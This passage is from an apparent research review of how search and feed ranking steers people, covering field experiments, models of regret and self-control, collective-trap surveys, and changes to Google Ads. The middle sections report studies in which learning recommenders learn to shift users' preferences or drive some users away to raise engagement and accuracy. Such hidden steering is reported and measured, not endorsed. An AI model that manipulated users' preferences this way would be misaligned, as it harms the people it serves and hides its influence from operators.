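*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports a more recent experiment on Google and Bing, run without either company's cooperation. The researchers built a browser extension, Powermeter, that hid the page for about 40 milliseconds after each search, picked an arrangement at random and displayed the results. It could reorder or hide items but never added any. The researchers personally recruited 85 people, who used it between September 2023 and January 2024. After discarding each person's first four days and any page the software could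 not read reliably, they had 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

When Powermeter moved Google's first result down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The table shows what proportion of its clicks a result lost under each change. The last four rows cover only the 3.2% of searches where Google displayed a shopping box.

| Change | Clicks lost |
|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | 44% |
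| First result moved to third place | More than 50% |
| Second result moved to third place | 39% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, first result moved to second place | 53% |
| Ads and shopping box added, first result moved to second place | 66% |

Whichever result Powermeter put first received the most clicks on average. Quality still mattered, because Google's own first choice got more clicks at the top than other results did when moved there.

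Mendler-Dünner and colleagues modelled the experiment on the Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price comparison service. Google moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Powermeter's changes were milder than Google's, so the researchers regard their figures as a lower bound.

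Eighty-five acquaintances are not a representative sample, but the Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place move in the United Kingdom. Whether the effect would last is less certain. The design assumes that altering one page doesn't change how people respond to the next, which is reasonable for occasional small swaps. But people who got worse results every day might stop trusting the search engine's first result or leave. In the Commission's investigation, an experiment on Bing ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

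### How a system could change its users without anyone intending it

Operators may also benefit from changing what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has claimed that feeds make their users more predictable. This could happen without anyone at the company planning it, because a system can improve its predictions either by learning more about users or by making them more predictable.

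*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes improving predictions by learning about users as they are from improving them by steering users towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Suppose a recommender wrongly predicts 30% of users' choices. A new version would be wrong about 28% of the choices those users make today, but once it is running, their behaviour changes and its error rate falls to 20%. Two points of the improvement come from learning and eight from steering. An operator that looks only at the final error rate can't tell how much came from each. Hardt and colleagues prove that an operator's performative power, its ability to change people's behaviour, limits how much it can gain by planning for steering. If it can barely change their behaviour, it does nearly as well by learning from the data it already has.

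Ordinary retraining creates a feedback loop that can steer people. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that best fits the data it helped produce, even if a different model would do better once people had adapted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system starts to exploit changes it causes in its own future inputs, which the paper calls auto-induced distributional shift. If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender can always improve its results by causing such a shift. Whether it learns to do so depends on how the operator trains it. A system that learns only from the immediate response to each item has no direct way to learn that changing users improves its later results.

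One experiment used a small game to test whether a program would give up reward now to change its future situation. The program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages half a point more per round than one that never does, but a program told to maximise only its current reward should never cooperate, so cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test.

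Simple learning programs passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies in parallel, repeatedly replacing the worst-performing fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but the selection favoured copies that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. An operator that tests several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best engagement after some months could, in principle, favour versions that change their users in the same way. Q-learning, another common method, failed the test in three of five runs without such selection.

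Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a reader an article increased her interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Selection among copies made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore came from driving readers away rather than changing their interests. Moving the programs between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple tests but not in this simulation.

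### A simulation of changing preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared a system that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised engagement over the whole interaction. The second used reinforcement learning, which finds a sequence of actions by trial and error. This design is realistic, since the paper cites work on such recommenders at YouTube and Meta.

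Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences could shift towards whatever they expected to be offered. Users in some parts of the preference range chose more consistently than others, so a recommender could satisfy them more reliably. The long-run system moved users away from their original preferences and concentrated them in one part of the range, and the short-run system did the same to a lesser degree. They also trained a long-run system with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences, or from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

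| System | Engagement | Value of the same items by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the short-run one, with items that users would originally have considered worthless. The penalty reversed this but lowered engagement somewhat, so the result depends on what the operator chooses to maximise.

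Both simulations assume that recommendations change preferences, so neither is evidence that they do. Krueger and colleagues built the shift into their news example and found that a different training method increases it. Carroll and colleagues made some simulated users more predictable to give the long-run system something to exploit, and they warn that real settings may lack this property. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of harmful influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

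### What would people have watched anyway?

Operators can easily count how many views come from clicks on recommendations, but this overstates how many views the recommender causes. By such counts, recommenders accounted for about 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue, according to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015). In the paper's example, someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. She might have searched for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation didn't cause the view. To measure the effect, researchers need to know what she would have done without the recommendation.

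Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, approximated this comparison with automated accounts. They selected the viewing histories of 125 users from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. About three-quarters of the 125 came from a rare group that watched a lot of far-right video. Four bots watched the first 60 videos in each history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a different rule, clicking on the top sidebar recommendation, a random sidebar recommendation or a random homepage recommendation.

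The bots that followed the recommender ended up with less partisan videos on average than the real user, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommender were pushing people towards extremes. The difference was small for people who watched mainstream news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. For the bot that took the top sidebar video, each additional far-right video in the first 60 was associated with a 0.003 wider gap on the partisanship scale. Ten more such videos would correspond to a gap 0.03 wider, over a third of the scale's standard deviation of 0.08.

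In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history began watching the videos a moderate user had watched. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had always watched moderate content, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially for bots with a long far-right history, and still showed an occasional far-right video 90 videos after the switch.

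Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots blindly following YouTube's recommendations from a given point watched more moderate videos than the real users went on to watch. They conclude that viewing mostly reflects users' own preferences, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The real users had chosen videos on a site that was showing them recommendations, so those recommendations may have shaped what the study counts as preference. The bots also had no opinions that a video could change. The study covered only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of activity into two or three days. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so the findings are not evidence of what the algorithm did before then.

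### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Experiments with real users can detect changes of opinion, which experiments with bots can't. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order instead of the usual ranking (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no effect on the users' polarisation or political attitudes.

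The experiment was part of a larger election project that produced four papers. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, interpreted the results as showing the limits of changing feed algorithms to reduce polarisation. But removing a ranking algorithm doesn't let researchers measure how it affected people when they first began using it. If the ranked feed had already led them to follow certain accounts, posts from those accounts would still fill a feed sorted by date.

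In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithmic feed on and off in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 active American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one, so some people in each group switched and others stayed. The table gives the difference between switching and staying, in percentage points.

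| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects at the 5% level, but switching it off did not. On a combined index of political attitudes, people who switched it on became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

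Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative political activists, whom they continued to follow after returning to the chronological feed. This helps explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the people who switched it on had been using the non-default feed. They might react to the algorithm more strongly than most users do.

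The results are from X in 2023, and the company has changed its ranking since. Gauthier and colleagues also mention an independent experiment that used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility to the other party up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This affected how users felt about political opponents. Some of a feed's political effect therefore seems to depend on particular kinds of post, and comparing whole feeds can miss this.

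### Do feeds make people more predictable?

These experiments don't settle Russell's claim, because they measured clicks, viewing, engagement and attitudes, not predictability. The X experiment comes closest. Users who follow more activists of one kind might become easier to predict, but the study shows only that their attitudes and the accounts they followed changed. The YouTube bots provide no evidence about the claim, because they followed fixed rules and had no preferences to alter.

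More accurate predictions wouldn't be enough evidence either, because a recommender gets better at predicting a person as it collects more data about her, even if she hasn't changed. To test this fairly, researchers would randomly assign people to different recommenders for several months, then give everyone the same choices and use the same prediction method and amount of data for each person. They would also have to track people who left, since in Krueger and colleagues' simulation the remaining users became easier to predict partly because others had gone.

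Recommenders' poor record at predicting individuals doesn't refute Russell's claim, because it shows how predictable people are now, not whether they are becoming more predictable. A system might also predict very well which posts a person will ignore. For now, the simulations make the claim plausible for systems that optimise long-run engagement, and the field experiments neither confirm nor contradict it.

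### Why clicks change more than opinions

An operator decides which posts appear and in what order, so it can change what people see within seconds, but their opinions change only if they read the posts, believe them and don't hear something different elsewhere. Suppose a new ranking raises the number of posts supporting a policy from 5 to 10 in every 100. Someone who sees 100 posts a day would see 245 more supportive posts in seven weeks. Those extra posts may barely affect her view if she has followed the debate for years and also gets news from television and friends.

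People also hold some attitudes more firmly than others. Gauthier and colleagues measured policy priorities and views on current events because they expected these to be less rigid than partisanship, and those were the attitudes that moved. Averages can hide changes too. If a feed moved half its users to the left and the other half equally far to the right, their average position would stay the same although the operator had influenced everyone. A measure of polarisation might detect this, but not if users on the left and right had swapped positions.

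Small average effects can still matter across a large population. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would raise the share of people on the conservative side of the old midpoint from 50% to about 55%. Most individuals would hardly notice a shift of this size. We can't assume it would keep growing after seven weeks, or that it would last, because the experiment measured attitudes only once after the change.

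All these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stayed the same. If an operator changes its ranking for everybody, creators may produce different posts and users may influence their friends. Hardt and colleagues assume that one person's feed doesn't affect another's behaviour, which is reasonable for a click on an ad but much less so for political opinion. The effect of a ranking on a whole society could therefore be larger or smaller than these experiments suggest.

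### Strong steering without loss of control

Performative power measures how much an operator can change people's behaviour, not whether people can still do what they set out to do. Someone searching for a train timetable clicks on the first result because she expects it to be the best. If the search engine moved the right page to second place, she might click on the wrong link, go back and try the next one. Her first click would have changed, but she would still find the timetable.

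People have less control when they can't tell that a result is worse. In an early trial of Powermeter, nothing in users' feedback indicated that they could notice its changes. A shopper who buys from the first shop listed may never learn that the third was cheaper. She still controls whether she gets the product, but she has much less control over whether she gets the best price.

An operator's power and a user's control can also increase together. If small changes in scores can reorder a feed, the operator can transform it by adjusting one weight, and a user may be able to transform her own feed by changing a few ratings. Hardt and colleagues distinguish power from harm and recommend using their measure to identify situations that need further investigation. A high value doesn't show whether users endorse the result or whether the steering amounts to manipulation.

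How easily people can undo the steering also matters. YouTube's sidebar recommendations changed within about 30 videos once the bots watched something else, so a user who wanted different suggestions there could get them fairly quickly. On X, people who left the algorithmic feed still followed the accounts it had led them to. They could unfollow those accounts in seconds, but some may not want to because they have come to agree with the posts.

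## Do people get what they would choose on reflection?

Whether steering reduces a user's control depends on whether she still gets what she wants. We therefore have to compare what a feed delivers with her endorsed preferences, meaning what she says she wants on reflection. Suppose she opens a video app at 10 pm, intending to watch for 20 minutes, and stops at 11:30. Judging by her behaviour, she was interested for 90 minutes, but the next morning she might say she had wanted to watch for only 20.

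Economists often infer preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference, and a recommender does the same when it treats a click as a request for more. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, applies to recommenders an objection that the economist Amartya Sen raised in the 1970s. Sen argued that we can't learn what people prefer from their choices alone, and that we also need introspection and discussion. The paper is mainly about second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, such as wishing not to want another video. A record of 90 minutes' viewing doesn't show whether the viewer had that wish.

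### Two selves and one account

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They compare it to a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, but she was hoping he would take it away. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in the model aims solely to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

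The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value of *v* from each item and could get *W* by spending that time elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more and a probability *p* that the impulsive self goes on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".

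A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self enjoys 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. It then wants to stop, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them costs her *W*, because she gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the phases together gives

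session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens as *p* rises when *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.75.

| *p* | Items she wanted | Items she didn't want | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
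| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

An operator that maximises watch time would choose *p* = 0.8, where she watches twice as much as she wants to and gains nothing overall. If it raised *p* any further, she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only *p* changes, the longest sessions leave the user with no net benefit. As the operator raised *p*, it would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, which may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

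Session length alone doesn't distinguish this from a real improvement. Suppose the operator starts at *p* = 0 and finds better videos, so that *q* rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Sessions lengthen from four items to five, and their value rises from 4 to 5. Raising *p* to 0.5 instead also lengthens sessions to five items, but their value falls to 3. An experiment that recorded only session length would show the same gain from both changes.

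Moreish content isn't always bad, because gripping videos may also be better. If each item were worth 2 + *p* instead of 2, the user would do best at *p* = 0.5, where a session of five items is worth 5 to her. Engagement would be a good guide to value up to that point. Beyond it, sessions would keep getting longer, up to about 11.5 items, while their value fell to zero.

The model shows that engagement data can mislead even a well-meaning operator, but it can't show how often this happens. It also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth, so nobody in it keeps using an app that makes her worse off on average. People who underestimate how long they will stay might keep using such an app.

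An operator would need some record of what users intended. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that the gap between intended and actual use was by far the strongest predictor of which social media sessions people regretted. Passive sensing can't observe that gap. Given one regretted and one unregretted session from the same person, the study's best model without that information would pick the regretted one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

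### How much use would people prevent?

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured self-control problems by giving people a way to limit their own app use. They define a self-control problem as consuming more than one would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit immediately.

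Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access, which they would have had no reason to do if they expected to stick to their own plans without the limits.

In a second randomised treatment, people earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less during the three weeks of payments, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less therefore seems to make people want them less later, as we would expect of a habit.

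Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that people without self-control problems would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a reduction of 31%. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because in the model each lapse also strengthens the habit behind later use. The 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment, but the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions, such as how fast habits fade. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave higher estimates.

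Participants varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in a policy brief on the same experiment, also titled *Digital addiction*, that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. The researchers estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits, so someone can overuse an app and still be better off than without it.

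The participants were not representative of American adults, but reweighting the sample to resemble the population raised the estimate. The surveys also helped people set limits that matched their own ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect without this help. The data are now six years old, and short videos have become much more popular since.

### Is the ranking to blame?

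People struggled with temptation long before recommender systems existed. Allcott and colleagues asked participants what they did too much or too little of. Exercise, saving for retirement and unhealthy food ranked alongside social media and smartphones. The 31% estimate also covers web browsers, and the experiment didn't compare different ways of ranking posts, so we can't tell from it how much of the overuse comes from recommender systems.

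Kleinberg and colleagues reply that a platform has far more power over temptation than a party host, because it can choose from an immense stock of content and keep testing what holds people's attention. It is as if the host could engineer each chip to make guests eat more. This argument makes an effect of ranking plausible but doesn't measure it. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, but a verdict in one case doesn't measure the effect either. In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment, people whose feeds were in date order spent less time on them, so ranking does increase use. We still need to know whether users endorse the extra posts they see.

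Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

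Participants rated the engagement feed only slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. If we score "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, a standard deviation can't exceed one point, so the difference is equivalent to at most six tweets in every 100 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". Participants rated the engagement feed's political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The feed also contained more tweets that expressed anger or hostility to the other political side.

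Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, but by users' own standards it was barely better than date order. This is the best evidence here that ranking itself, and not just temptation in general, can make what people do differ from what they would endorse. But the clear mismatch concerns political tweets, and people slightly preferred the engagement feed for tweets overall. The comparison with date order may also understate the algorithm's effect over time, since the algorithm influences whom people follow.

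Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about 20. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement feed. Most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, while hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same. People may endorse hearing from those who agree with them. However, the third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, about half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so civil posts from opponents may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed was much less hostile and did not increase exposure to like-minded content.

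### Feeds built from what people say they want

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label posts on X by 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement and novelty. They then reordered each user's feed according to how much of each value the user wanted to see. One experiment took these preferences from a questionnaire given to 141 people. In the other, 250 people set the weight of each value themselves and watched the feed change. Participants could tell the new feed from the original when neither was labelled, although this became harder when they combined several values.

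The new order had almost nothing in common with the engagement order. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation was 0.06, which means the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. A random order would do so about 50% of the time, so the low correlation alone doesn't show that the new feeds reflected anyone's values. The recognition test provides evidence that they did, but it doesn't show that people were glad to have the feeds they asked for.

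One objection to relying on stated preferences is that people describe the person they would like to be. *Alexandria* (2025) let users raise or lower many values in their feeds, and those they often raised included knowledge (72.3%), usefulness (56.8%) and wisdom (54.5%). Someone who asks for wisdom may aspire to it but be bored by a feed that provides it. Her behaviour would then be better evidence of what she wants than her stated preferences.

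Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, ran a small test of this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. The extension asks users about their preferences while they scroll and suggests new ones. It then inserts and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm. In a ten-day study with 15 people, some used the full system, while others had to remember to update their preferences and start the changes to their feed themselves.

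| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference changes per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Videos that users of the full system had asked for took up a larger share of their time than of their feed, which suggests that the stated preferences were more than aspirations. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only 15 people. The system also based some of its suggestions on what people watched, so it may have led them to state preferences that were already close to their behaviour.

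The way researchers ask people what they want can also change the answer. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds built from an interview with feeds that people specified through a structured form. Overall, participants preferred both to a baseline feed. They had no preference between the form-based feed and the baseline 44% of the time, but only 22% of the time for the interview-based feed, because more of them strongly liked or disliked it. The same person could therefore appear to have mild or intense preferences depending on the method.

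*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults a fixed number of coins to divide among types of content. It recorded a gap if someone gave low-quality news no more than one coin and then engaged with it in a mock feed of eight posts. Unlike a series of yes-or-no questions, a fixed budget makes people set priorities. But this method would also record a gap for someone who is happy to see a little celebrity gossip, spends her coins on things she cares about more, and then clicks on the gossip.

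Stated preferences are more trustworthy when people give something up to act on them. The participants who kept their time limits for weeks gave up access to apps they would otherwise have used, so their preference is less likely to be wishful thinking than a request for more wisdom.

### When nobody wants to leave alone

All these studies concern what each person wants from their own feed or phone. People may also care who else uses a platform, which they can't change through their own behaviour. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this by asking more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok or Instagram.

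The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They used a procedure that rewards honest answers, because a student's answer affects whether a deal takes place but not its price. They then asked how much the student would need if all participating students at the same university were also being paid to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether the student would want all participants' accounts deactivated, including their own, and whether they would pay for this or need to be paid. They told students that this would happen if the study recruited two-thirds of the students at their university.

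| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if the others are leaving too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

By the usual economic measure, the first row shows that users benefit from the apps. The last row shows that, on average, they would rather the apps did not exist. Both can be true because the first row compares using TikTok with being the only student without it. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, being on TikTok while others use it is worth −$28. Leaving alone would lower that by $59, to −$87. So she stays, although she would be better off if everyone left. Students without an account would also pay for others to leave, on average $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, the most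 common reason was fear of missing out.

These figures come from a working paper, and Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report the same reversal from positive to negative in the version published in the *American Economic Review*. When the researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps, students wanted to keep them. This suggests that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies or enjoying the idea of banning something. Students were unsure that a mass deactivation would happen, putting the chance at about 45% for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less.

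Every student in the study could delete the app at any time, but she couldn't control how many classmates kept it, which largely determined how much worse off she would be if she left. In the terms of *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, the students could attain the goal of a campus without TikTok if they all left, but they had no system that would reliably bring this about. Students deciding separately would each compare −$28 for staying with −$87 for leaving alone, and stay. Their freedom to quit therefore doesn't show that they control the outcome as a group.

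Some groups have created systems that let people commit to a choice together. Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, an American campaign in which parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed it, so no family has to go first. More than 145,000 families have joined.

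It is less clear what the students wanted as a group. Only 48% of Instagram's users were worse off because it existed, so a majority vote among users might keep it, even though the average user would pay $10 to remove it. For TikTok, the figure was 64%, but removing it would still take away an app that the other 36% didn't want to lose.

The trap doesn't depend on a recommender either. Bursztyn and colleagues show that it can arise among perfectly rational people with no self-control problems, and 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands said they would prefer a world without any of those brands. A recommender could still make the trap worse. If a feed that is harder to put down keeps one student online longer, her friends have more reason to be there too, and habit may then keep all of them there. Allcott and colleagues point out this possibility, but their model doesn't include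 it.

### Overriding people for their own good

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is sometimes a poor choice. Someone who planned to spend 20 minutes online but stayed for an hour because a friend had posted wedding photos may have set too short a limit rather than lacked self-control. If so, an operator that cut her off after 20 minutes would be holding her to a plan she had good reason to change.

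Allcott and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they would want to spend with a feature. Some features are so enjoyable that people would want to allow themselves more time with them, while others make people want to restrict their future use. Both kinds increase time on the app, but only the second exploits a self-control problem. Users make this distinction themselves, so no regulator or company has to judge what is good for them.

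A limit can also allow people to change their minds. In the 2020 experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could not extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, even a two-minute wait may help someone decide more calmly, while still letting them use the app when they have a good reason. Most limits built into phones let users override them immediately. Allcott and colleagues regard how long the delay should be as an open question.

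Who interprets the preferences also matters. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that a platform or government could use value-based ranking to force its own values on people. Even an operator that correctly guessed its users' deeper wishes and overrode their clicks to match would gain control over the feed without giving users any. A user keeps control when she sets her own limit and can lift it after a short wait.

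It is harder to judge whether teenagers get what they would choose on reflection, because some may have no settled preference to compare with their behaviour. According to Allcott and colleagues, adolescents may not yet have well-formed long-run preferences about social media, and may therefore have little interest in limiting their own use. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 restricts what they do without relying on what they say they want.

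## What do advertisers still decide?

Unlike most users, advertisers pay the platform, and they usually know what they want from it, such as selling more shoes at a profit. They can let the platform choose an audience, set bids, decide where an ad appears and, increasingly, make the ad itself. A loss of control should be easier to spot among advertisers than among users because a business can check whether it made money, although the platform that runs the ads also supplies most of the figures on how well they performed.

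### When the agent knows more than the client

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal (here the advertiser) delegates work to an agent (the platform) whose interests may differ and whose actions the principal can't easily verify. *How Feature Changes of a Dominant Ad Platform Shape Advertisers' Human Agency* (Salminen, Jansen and Mustak, 2022) applies the idea to Google, which knows far more about each campaign than the advertiser does because it influences prices, ranks ads and matches them to searches.

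Suppose a shop earns $20 on each sale before advertising costs, and spending another $100 on advertising would bring in four more sales. The shop would lose $20 by spending the money, while the platform would collect $100. A shop that knew this would not spend the extra $100, but it relies on the platform's reports to find out. The two sides' interests overlap in the long run, because advertisers that keep losing money tend to leave.

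The reports can also influence what advertisers aim for. Salminen and colleagues point out that Google's ad platform offered no measure of customer lifetime value, which is what a customer is worth to a business over the years. A business that relies on Google's figures may therefore neglect lifetime value and pursue quick sales.

### Counting changes to Google Ads

To find out whether Google was leaving advertisers with less choice, Salminen and colleagues collected 362 articles about changes to its ad platform between 2015 and 2020 from two trade publications, Search Engine Land and Marketing Land. One researcher judged whether each change increased or reduced advertisers' ability to choose and act independently, or did neither, and a second reviewed the results. For example, faster access to data on searches counted as an increase, and the loss of a way to share ads as a reduction.

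| Year | Articles | Widened choice | Narrowed choice | Widening articles per narrowing article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 83.6% | 6.6% | 12.8 |
| 2016 | 86 | 76.7% | 12.8% | 6.0 |
| 2017 | 66 | 62.1% | 27.3% | 2.3 |
| 2018 | 65 | 44.6% | 32.3% | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 47 | 66.0% | 17.0% | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 37 | 32.4% | 35.1% | 0.9 |
| All years | 362 | 63.5% | 20.7% | 3.1 |

Overall, more articles described Google changes that widened advertisers' choice than changes that narrowed it, contrary to what the researchers had expected. But the share of narrowing articles rose from 6.6% to 35.1%, with a break in 2019, and in 2020 they outnumbered widening articles for the first time, by 13 to 12.

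Most of that rise came from a fall in reported additions. Articles about narrowing changes increased from 4 to 13, while those about widening changes fell from 51 to 12. If the trade press had still reported 51 widening changes in 2020, the narrowing share would have been about 17%. Google may have added fewer options by then, or the two publications may have covered fewer of them.

Counting also gives every change the same weight, although one removed setting may matter more than ten new reports. The last column of the table shows how much weight narrowing changes would need to balance the widening ones. Over the whole period, the balance turns negative if the average narrowing change matters more than about three times as much as the average widening one. A difference that large is plausible for some pairs of changes. In 2018, for example, advertisers gained the ability to edit campaigns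 from an overview page but lost the option to keep display ads out of all mobile apps. In 2020, Google began applying some of its own recommendations to advertisers' accounts without listing them in the record of changes, which made them harder for advertisers to notice.

Some of the coding is debatable as well. The researchers counted more prominent recommendations as narrowing, on the grounds that these encourage impulsive choices, even though advertisers could ignore them. Other narrowing changes protected the public, such as a ban on ads for payday loans. The trade press also can't report algorithm changes that Google keeps secret.

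Salminen and colleagues also surveyed 193 people who had used Google Ads. On average, they rated the importance of making seven kinds of decision themselves at 4.2 out of 5. Targeting mattered most to them, followed by the budget, while bids for individual keywords and the choice of which ad to show mattered least. Most liked Google's recommendations, and on the whole they didn't feel the company was taking away their ability to choose. Their answers varied most on whether they feared being replaced by automation.

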